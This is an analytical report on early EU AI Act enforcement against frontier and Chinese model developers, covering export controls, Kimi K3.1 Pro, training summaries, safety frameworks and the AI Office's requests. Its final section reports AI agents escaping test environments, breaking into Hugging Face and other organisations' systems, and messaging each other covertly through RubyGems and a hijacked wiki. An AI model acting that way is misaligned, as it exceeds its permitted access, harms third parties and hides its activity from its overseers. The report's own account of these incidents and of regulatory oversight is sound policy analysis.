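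Some technologies could not leave China at all. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* lists AI with high success rates at generating malicious code, escaping test environments and replicating itself, dangers that also appear in the EU's discussion of cyber offence and loss of control. But an export ban restricts who may receive a technology, so a Chinese company could still build such a model and use it in China. According to the law firm Akin's summary, *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the ban on malicious-code tools is aimed at those that could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems.

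The list is still a draft, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described it as a proposal on 3 December. However, a requirement that companies register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry beforehand took effect immediately. *技术出口目录修订* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, gives the licensing of model weights to foreign users as an example of what companies must register. The form asks about the recipient, the end use and the secrecy grade. ChinaTalk's description of it mentions no safety test results.

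China's proposed export controls would treat published weights leniently. They would not cover technology that is already public. For new open-source releases, the ministry plans automatic licences that let exports go ahead on registration, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. Jincheng Tongda & Neal caution companies against treating these concessions as already in force. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish their biggest models before the rule becomes final.

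This leniency is commercially motivated, since open models have won Chinese companies users all over the world. The result is odd for safety, because a company would need an ordinary licence to sell its weights to one foreign customer but would need only to register to release them irreversibly to everyone.

Registration seems to be quick. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) reports that, according to a post by an account affiliated with state television, DeepSeek and MiniMax had finished registering within a week. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models (Lianhe Zaobao, *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*). A week leaves little time to examine a frontier model, so registration is probably a check on who exports what.

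### How the AI Act applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It first sold access through its own API, then put the weights on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model is a hard test of the EU rules because it is more capable than most that Europeans can download and its developer has no obvious European presence.

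Moonshot almost certainly has obligations under the Act. The model writes text and code for any purpose, so it is a general-purpose model. Moonshot placed it on the market by publishing the weights, even though Hugging Face hosts the files and a user in Berlin may run them on a private server. Moonshot is therefore the provider, and the model was released too recently to qualify for the grace period.

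#### Is it in the upper tier?

Moonshot's duties depend heavily on whether training took more than 10^25 operations. ChinaTalk gives no figure for K3.1 Pro, but a rough estimate is possible. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese technology news report, puts the model at 2.8 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 104 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each active parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. At that rate the model would reach the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens:

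*6 × 104 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 10^25*

Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its 2025 flagship, on 15.5 trillion tokens. If it used at least as much text for K3.1 Pro, basic training alone brings the model close to the threshold. Moonshot's large-scale further training on top of Kimi K3 also counts towards the total. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but it suggests that Moonshot should have checked whether it had to notify the Commission. If the total is below the threshold, the Commission can still designate the model as having systemic risk.

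If the model is below the threshold, the open-source exemption could spare Moonshot some paperwork, but the licence probably does not qualify. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement to offer it to others as a service. The Commission's guidelines treat such requirements as incompatible with a free and open-source licence.

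#### The authorised representative

As a provider from outside the EU, Moonshot also needs an authorised representative inside it. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up its documentation, keeps a copy for the AI Office for ten years and answers the office's questions. If the representative thinks the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. The representative gives the office a contact in the EU, but the fines in Article 101 fall on the provider. There is no public record of a representative for Moonshot, although the Act does not require companies to announce one.

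#### European companies that use the model

Many Europeans will use Chinese models through European products. Ecosia, a German search engine, dropped the French developer Mistral this autumn in favour of open models including Qwen, GLM and Kimi, according to Observator News' *UE testează modele chinezești de inteligență artificială*. Its chief executive said Mistral was a year behind its competitors, and the company said the switch had roughly halved its costs.

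Ecosia does not become the provider of Kimi by using it. Ecosia is responsible for its own search service, while Moonshot keeps the duties on the model. But if a developer clearly excludes the EU from where its model may be used, the Commission's guidelines treat a European company that builds the model into a product as the provider. Tencent, another Chinese developer, has used licences for its Hunyuan models that do not apply in the EU. A European start-up that ignored such a clause could take on duties it cannot meet, because it would know little about how Tencent trained the model.

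### What the record shows about Chinese providers

The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code of Practice, from August 2025, included no Chinese companies. Webtekno's *AB Siber Ajansı'nın Çinli Yapay Zekâ Modellerini Gizlice Test Ettiği Ortaya Çıktı*, a Turkish report on the EU's testing of Chinese models, states that Chinese providers have not signed, but gives no source. News coverage does not indicate that Moonshot has signed. Signing is voluntary, so a provider that does not sign breaks no rule.

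There is also no report of a training summary from Moonshot or any other Chinese provider. This is stronger evidence of non-compliance than the missing representative, because the Act requires the summary to be public, though a company could have posted one on its website without journalists noticing.

Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the first requests for information went to companies in China as well as to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and a larger group received questions about copyright and training data. The Commission has not published the names, so it is unknown whether Moonshot received either set of questions, or whether any Chinese company has replied in full.

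Answering the AI Office may be difficult even for a willing company. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. If Chinese officials counted the AI Office as such a body and withheld approval, Moonshot would have to choose between a European fine and breaking Chinese law. The draft export controls could make answering harder still, because they would require a licence for source code, which the AI Office can request.

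Some of the safety questions also apply better to hosted models than to open ones. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes questions about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Moonshot can monitor customers of its own service, but not what people do with copies on their own machines.

### What the AI Office could order

Open weights let the AI Office test a model without anyone's permission. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, are already running Chinese models. A Commission spokesman said the research centre uses its own secure servers and has not sought special access or licences from the developers (LB.ua, *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту*, 2026, a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report). The tests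 are research, not a formal evaluation under Article 92, but they could give the AI Office reason to open one. They would not show what data Moonshot used or how it protects its unreleased models.

If an evaluation found that K3.1 Pro gave serious help to someone planning an attack, the Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw or recall the model. Moonshot could obey by closing its European accounts and deleting the files from Hugging Face. But it could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded, or force those people to install a safer version.

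The model's size limits the damage somewhat. According to IT之家, the weights are about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes compressed. Holding them in memory would take about 70 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 18 for the compressed version, so few people can run the model at home. The most important European users are companies with their own servers and the cloud services that rent to everyone else, and regulators can find those. But an order under Article 93 binds only the provider. To reach anyone else, authorities would need other laws, such as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That law lets national authorities order hosting sites to remove illegal content, but it is unclear whether a withdrawn model would count as illegal content.

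Fines are also a weak threat. The Commission can collect them through national courts wherever in the EU a company has assets, but it has no comparable way to collect them through Chinese courts. A publisher of open weights may also lose much less by leaving Europe than the developer in the earlier calculation would. Moonshot would lose its paying customers in Europe, but Europeans could still download the model from other sites, and Moonshot would keep the influence that comes with having many users.

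Safeguards for an open model therefore have to be in place before release. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data, saying that its open weights should not advance the frontier of cyber capability, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model solved 81% of the problems in the company's own hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. A rival DeepSeek model scored 85.7% on the same test, according to IT之家's table of results, so someone who wants a Chinese model that is good at hacking could choose another one. Users with enough computing power could also train the missing skills back into K3.1 Pro.

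The filtering reached every user in every country because Moonshot built it into the weights. There is no evidence that Moonshot did this because of European law. The AI Office would have the most influence over a Chinese developer at the same stage, before publication, but Moonshot had little need to deal with it then. It could train the model in China and upload the weights without European approval.

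## What developers have done in response

Developers have responded to the EU rules mainly with documents. By December 2026 most of the large American developers had signed the Code of Practice, and Meta, which refused to sign, had still published summaries of its models' training data. It is much harder to show that European law has changed how any of them trains, tests or releases a model, because American state laws and the companies' own policies call for many of the same steps, and companies rarely say which of these they are responding to.

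### Who signed the Code, and who did not

The European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Its April list was longer and included small firms such as Accexible, but the large developers appear on both. Neither Meta nor any large Chinese developer is on the September list.

The signatories' explanations suggest that signing required little change. Anthropic wrote that the Code's mandatory frameworks "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy", the safety policy it had already adopted voluntarily. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission gained its power to fine, presented EU compliance as an extension of testing and paperwork that the company had done for years. Both companies have an interest in this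 account, which makes them look like leaders rather than firms that a regulator had to push.

Meta announced that it would not sign the Code, arguing that it would hold back innovation and that Europe had taken "the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025). Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta had still not signed when the Commission's enforcement powers began. Meta still has to comply with the Act itself.

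Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and declined the chapters on transparency and copyright. This suggests that it objects more to disclosing training data than to safety procedures. That reading fits its federal lawsuit against a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and violates its freedom of speech (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*).

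Signing the Code of Practice is weak evidence that a developer complies with the AI Act. The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data, whether or not it signs, and the record on these summaries shows that signing and compliance can differ widely.

### Training summaries

The duty to publish a summary of training data began on 2 August 2025. Four months later, the European think tank Open Future reported in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had all released new models in Europe with only a few sentences each about the data. All three had signed the Code. Open Future suspected that they were delaying until the Commission could fine them.

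In March 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz reviewed five public summaries of training data in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Most came from open-source projects, and OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, counted 39 summaries in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By 2 December the lab had found 80 for its running tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. It also listed 46 models that in its preliminary view need a summary and have none, 14 of them Google's.

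The legal duty was the same in March as in August, but from 2 August companies could be fined for ignoring it. This is good evidence that the threat of fines moved companies that the legal duty alone had not. Some of the growth in published summaries occurred because developers released more models and researchers got better at finding documents that companies had put on obscure pages. California's training-data law is a less convincing explanation, because it took effect in January 2026 and the leading developers still had no summary on the EU's template in March.

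The summaries contain little detail. The lab grades each one from A+ to F for transparency and again for usefulness, using a method that *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) developed from the Act's text and the official template. The best grades went to small, mostly open projects such as the French start-up Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. The leading American companies mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and a C or D+ for usefulness. In August the lab reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the template asks for them. Most also failed to say which version of Common Crawl, a regularly updated public archive of web pages, they had used. Without these details, a newspaper can learn almost nothing from the summaries about whether a developer copied its articles.

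The researchers based these grades on their own reading of the duty, and they want more disclosure than many companies think the law requires. But anyone can verify the omissions by checking them against the template.

Chinese developers have done more here than news coverage suggested. In August the lab could find only one Chinese company's summary, from MiniMax, but by December it had also graded summaries from Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek. None of the 80 summaries is from Moonshot or Alibaba.

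### Safety frameworks

Compliance with the Code's safety chapter is harder to check from outside, because signatories send their full frameworks to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. OpenAI's public version is its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which can be compared with the Code's main requirements: risk tiers, safeguards for each tier and a forecast of when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far.

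OpenAI sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control. A model in the middle tier for weapons gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". The document describes safeguards in general terms without matching them to tiers, and it contains no forecast. OpenAI says it decides whether a model has reached a threshold by a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The public can't tell whether the confidential version fills these gaps.

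*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French non-profit SaferAI, is the most detailed scoring of such documents. It scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the science only partly explains the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audit.

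The study graded Anthropic's written promises against practice in other dangerous industries, so the company's score of 34% does not mean that it meets a third of the Code. A company may also do more or less than it promises in writing.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, compares companies more broadly. Its *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, judged that companies' practices fell short of the standard set by the EU's Code. For the July edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The panel noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and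 EU deadlines approached, but found that these still sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

For each developer, the table lists its position on the Code, its safety framework's July grade from the Future of Life Institute, and the AI Accountability Lab's grades for the training summary of one major model.

| Developer | Code of Practice | Safety framework | Training summary: transparency / usefulness |
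|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | B- | C / D+ (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | Signed | C+ | C+ / D+ (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Google | Signed | C | C+ / C (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Meta | Refused | C- | C / D+ (Muse Spark) |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | C / C (Grok 4.5) |
| Alibaba | Not signed | D- | None found |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | F | D+ / D+ (DeepSeek-V4) |
| Mistral | Signed | F | C / C (Mistral Large 3) |

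Signing the Code is a poor predictor of a company's grades. Meta, which did not sign, got a better grade for its safety framework than xAI and Mistral, which both signed the safety chapter, and the same marks for its training summary as Anthropic, which also signed. Mistral, the only European company of the nine and a signatory to the whole Code, came last overall, and the panel advised it to publish a full safety framework. Not having published one may not be a breach, since signatories can give their frameworks to the AI Office in confidence and the safety chapter applies only to models in the upper tier.

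### One practice for the world or one for Europe

A de facto Brussels Effect would require developers to extend these practices outside Europe because of the European rules. OpenAI is the best-documented case, and its conduct matches what the economics of divisible products would predict.

OpenAI has one governance framework for the whole world and assesses each model once for customers in every country. The parts that exist only for Europe are administrative. OpenAI Ireland Limited is the official provider of the company's upper-tier models in the EU, and its board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes", while an American entity is responsible for compliance with California's law. Customers can use a form linked from OpenAI's *EU AI Act* help page to request model documentation or complain about copyright under the Code. For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI also promises to consider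 every six months whether to update its risk report. The Code is the reason for this promise, but OpenAI sells the same models in America, so if a review found a new danger, the company would know about it for all its users.

Watermarking may be a case of European rules spreading beyond Europe. OpenAI links its plans to mark more kinds of AI-generated content, including text, to its commitments under a second EU code, which covers the transparency of such content. It describes this as a change to its systems generally. However, the code supports the Act's rules on deepfakes and chatbots and has little to do with catastrophic risk.

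Evidence from outside the AI industry covers more companies but in less depth. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation dataset of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and more of these are in the United States than in any other country. The article also distinguishes influence from impact, since a company can mention the Act without changing its products because of it. Most of these companies use AI but don't build frontier models.

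### Products that reached Europe late or not at all

Companies can also respond to regulation by withholding products, which would weaken the EU's influence and reduce Europeans' access to AI. The best data come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. The paper covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the United Kingdom.

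GovAI's researchers used public sources to judge the most likely cause of each delay. Of 68 delays and non-releases, they attributed 56 mainly to regulation, according to Euronews (2026). (The 68 appear to combine EU and UK cases, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 67.) Data protection was the main obstacle, and it delayed images, audio and live video more than text. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any delay, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

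This is only partly reassuring for the Act, because the data stop in May 2026, and until August a developer could release a model in Europe, neglect its duties under the Act and face no fine. Enforcement, which might cause delays, has only just begun. The study also ends before June, when a US government order, rather than any European rule, cut off foreign users from two Anthropic models.

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its rate of delays was still nearly two thirds of the EU's, so much of the problem seems to come from the data-protection law they share.

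Legal reasons are hard to separate from commercial ones, because a company that prefers not to launch has an incentive to blame the law. Meta delayed or withheld 26% of its releases in the EU, the highest rate of the four companies. All four faced the same law, so part of the gap must come from Meta's products or choices. Meta may have wanted to do more with personal data, or it may have put less effort into clearing its models with regulators, but the cause isn't clear from the public record. The web version of Claude 3 Opus reached the EU 71 days after its American release. A delay that short could reflect legal checks or a decision to launch in the home market first.

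The clearest dispute over motives concerns Apple's new assistant, Siri AI. In June 2026 Apple said that iPhone and iPad users in the EU would not get it. The dispute involves the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest platforms open their devices to rivals (Markeviciute, 2026, *The EU's Digital Markets Act*). According to Point.md's *Запуск Siri AI в странах ЕС перенесли из-за регуляторных требований*, Apple blamed EU officials for rejecting its proposals, one of which would have given competing assistants secure access to the same functions. The Commission replied that Apple itself had decided not to launch, and that it had asked for a complete exemption, which the law does not allow.

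Apple had a real legal problem, but it also had a commercial interest in denying rival assistants the access that Siri has. In such cases, it is useful to ask whether the company could have launched by giving something up. If it could, the law allowed the launch on conditions that the company chose not to accept.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked an earlier OpenAI delay to the AI Act, a delay at Apple to the Digital Markets Act, and one at Meta to the GDPR. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun, so OpenAI's delay can't have been a response to the frontier rules.

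### What companies promised on their own, and took back

Anthropic and others began publishing voluntary safety policies in September 2023, before there was any binding rule on frontier models. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, sixteen companies promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish such policies, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Several of these policies contained a promise to stop developing a model if it became dangerous faster than the company could make it safe.

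In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause even if its rivals did not. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided such pledges, and that some companies had made them depend on what competitors do. The EU's rules were already binding at the time, and three of the four companies had signed the Code.

The Code did not prevent developers from weakening their commitments. Signatories must base "go/no-go decisions" on whether a model's risks are acceptable (Future of Life Institute, 2025), but they write the criteria themselves. SaferAI's reviewers had already noticed several companies measuring their risk against that of their competitors, which would let standards fall across the whole industry. A developer that once promised to stop on its own, and now promises to stop only if others do, can still follow the Code's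 procedure in full.

Uneven regulation across countries is a plausible motive for the retreat, because a company that pauses alone falls behind unregulated rivals. But companies would face the same pressure if no country regulated AI.

Nine months later Anthropic moved the other way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. No EU rule requires such a waiting period, and lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to internal use like this at all.

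These steps could reduce risk more directly than a training summary. But Anthropic can drop them as easily as it dropped the pause commitment, because no regulator in Brussels or California can enforce them unless the company writes them into a legally enforceable framework.

### Whether the EU deserves the credit

California's SB 53, the EU's Code and the companies' older policies overlap so much that any of the three could explain most changes in the companies' conduct. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the American think tank CSIS, compares nine frameworks, including six state bills, the Code's safety chapter and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers should write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks.

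Companies also influence lawmakers. CSIS notes that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding failed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar overlap between rules and industry practice in Europe. It compared the safety measures in the Code's third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies and found that, for most measures, at least five companies had already published something relevant. The researchers cautioned that relevant text is not full compliance, but a developer that already did most of what the Code requires had little left to change.

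California's influence is hard to separate from the EU's in OpenAI's framework, which the company uses both as its California framework and as the public summary of its EU framework. The document's definition of systemic risk includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, the same figures California uses, and its four risk categories match the Code's. Anthropic signed the Code in 2025 and published its Frontier Compliance Framework that December. It wrote the framework to meet California's publication rule and announced it as a response to SB 53.

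Researchers can partly separate the causes. METR (2025) wrote a template for safety frameworks that marks which clauses come from the Code, SB 53 or neither. Marking successive versions of real frameworks in the same way would show whether and when developers added the clauses that only Europe requires.

The Code covers harmful manipulation, which no American state law treats as a risk in its own right. Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the Code. Google DeepMind (2025) did not credit Europe for the update, attributing it to work with outside experts, lessons from earlier versions and evolving best practice. The company kept manipulation in the next version, of April 2026, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI covers the risk but has not set tiers for it. Anthropic's announcement of its California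 framework lists cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, but not manipulation. European influence is a reasonable explanation for this pattern, though its effects so far have been small.

The cleanest comparison would come from developers that the EU regulates but California does not, because the computation used to train their largest model falls between the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and California's of 10^26. The largest Chinese models are in that range, and Mistral's may be. As of June 2026, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published a full safety framework, while the American developers that California also regulates had.

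On that evidence, California and the companies' own policies explain the published frameworks better than the EU does. But the evidence comes from before the Commission could issue fines, and training summaries became much more common only after it could. If Mistral and the Chinese developers start publishing frameworks in 2027 while their largest models are still below California's threshold, European enforcement will be the most likely reason.

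## What the first months of enforcement show

In the four months after its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office sent developers two rounds of requests for information. There is no public sign that it has evaluated a model, ordered a provider to change anything or imposed a fine. Enforcement of other EU laws also started slowly. A bigger problem than the slow start is that the office depends on answers from companies that do not always know what their own models have done.

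### The incidents that came first

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a report on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, Anthropic found its cases by reviewing more than 140,000 test runs, apparently because of OpenAI's disclosure. That suggests nobody at the company had noticed them when they happened.

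Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, Commission officials said on 31 July, according to a Reuters story carried by The Indian Express. The officials said both companies would send more details, but did not describe what they had already been told and left open whether the Commission would follow up formally. Members of the European Parliament had no advance warning. Brando Benifei, who leads the Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.

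The early notice is weak evidence that cooperation works. The Commission could not yet compel companies to share information in July, but the companies were about to publish the news and lost little by telling a regulator first. Lawyers also disagree on whether the Act required them to report, since the models were in testing. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable.

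### The requests of 24 August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on Monday 24 August, 22 days after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, as does Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn the following weekend, which may explain the later date.

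One set of questions concerned safety and security. As Virkkunen described it to Euractiv, the Commission wanted to know:

- how developers protect their models, both digitally and physically, so that neither people nor AI can steal them
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outside the company
- how they monitor a model's use after release.

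The other set was about how companies comply with EU copyright rules. It went to those that had not published a training summary or had not answered informal inquiries.

Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions. A week later, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave the same figure for both sets of questions together, according to Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Both accounts could be right if some companies received both sets. Mätzler's description suggests that they did, since providers in the upper tier received questions about Article 55 on top of the others. According to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

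The Commission at first withheld the names of the companies that received requests. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports Regnier's explanation that these were simple requests for information and that dialogue with all the companies was continuing. In August Virkkunen said that some providers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. In October she named OpenAI and Anthropic, and krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* reported that the Commission had asked all large developers, including Google, about their safety measures. Either the list had grown since August or the October report was loosely worded.

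The AI Office's copyright questions may have prompted developers to publish more training summaries. The Office sent the questions between the AI Accountability Lab's two counts of these summaries. The second count was about twice the first and included three more large Chinese developers. Chinese companies were among the recipients, although nobody has confirmed that these three were. The questions cannot explain the whole rise, but this is the clearest case in which an action by the AI Office may have changed what developers do.

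### What a "simple" request can compel

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler. Under EU competition law, a company may decline a simple request and must reply only to a formal decision. According to Mondaq, the AI Act works the same way for AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. A company that replies voluntarily can still be fined if its reply is incorrect or misleading.

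The rules for models are stricter. Article 91, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. A provider "shall supply the information requested", so on the text of the law even a simple request requires a reply. A developer that ignores one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same maximum as for skipping a risk assessment. Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), which carries a report by the news agency dpa, also describes the requests to Chinese companies as binding.

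The Commission seems ready to give companies a second chance. Euractiv reported that if a company did not answer a request, the Commission could send another, and the company would risk a fine if it ignored that one too. Article 101 does not require a second request. If the Commission sends one anyway, a company that wants more time can ignore the first at little risk. A false or incomplete answer is riskier, because Article 101 does not postpone the fine for misleading information until a second request.

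The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings before the Commission can impose a fine. Even if the Commission had sent findings in the first week of December, it could not have imposed a fine before the last week of the month.

No company is known to have refused. Virkkunen said in November that the companies had answered the first round and that the AI Office was analysing their replies, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

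### Missing reports and a second round

In September, attention moved to incidents that OpenAI had not fully reported. According to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026), OpenAI's models had used websites and communication channels that the company's internal rules forbade. One was RubyGems, a platform for software developers, which the agents reportedly used to exchange messages before the Hugging Face intrusion.

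A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The article also noted that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it. The missing report may therefore not be a breach, but it shows that each company initially decides which incidents to report formally to the AI Office.

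OpenAI did file a report on another case, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send each other messages. Regnier confirmed the report but would not say when OpenAI filed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The incident happened in the spring, and the Code of Practice allows at most 15 days for a first report. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met that deadline without knowing when it discovered the incident and when it filed. Regnier also implied some criticism, saying that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company will take.

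In October Euronews, followed by other outlets, reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Hardwareluxx, summarising the Euronews report, wrote that the Commission had found the companies' voluntary information insufficient and was demanding more on security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The August requests covered the same subjects, so the October reports may describe those letters. In November Virkkunen mentioned only one earlier round of requests and spoke of investigations as something the Commission could still open, which also suggests this. The Commission was probably gathering information, without formally accusing either company.

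The second round is easier to date. On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic alone. Putting together ECO's report and the summary by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked:

1. how many incidents had happened, and which of them affected the EU
2. which models had behaved in unexpected ways
3. how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
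4. what they knew about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the office needed to ask because it has no overall picture, even though the companies file incident reports. She said the office had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. She also said that other developers had had incidents.

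Because of this last explanation, a company can answer the first question honestly and still give a figure that is too low, as Anthropic would have done if the Commission had asked in June. An accurate count requires each company to search its old test runs, and the Commission can fine a company for a wrong answer only if it was given intentionally or negligently. The fourth question matters for future reporting because the AI Office relies on developers to monitor their own models. If newer models are harder to monitor, the incident reports it receives will become less complete, even from companies that take the duty seriously.

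### Who checks the answers

The AI Office unit that evaluates the most capable models has 36 people, according to The Next Web. Virkkunen has indicated that about ten companies received the safety questions, which would leave fewer than four people per company to analyse replies, follow new releases and prepare tests. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

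Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. That figure may not be comparable with the 36, who work on the top tier, because the 160 would supervise all general-purpose models. If the figures are comparable, the office would need to add about 30 people a year. Christoph adds that few independent evaluators anywhere are qualified to test frontier models. The 2026 amendment also gave the office more work by putting it in sole charge of AI systems that providers build on their own models.

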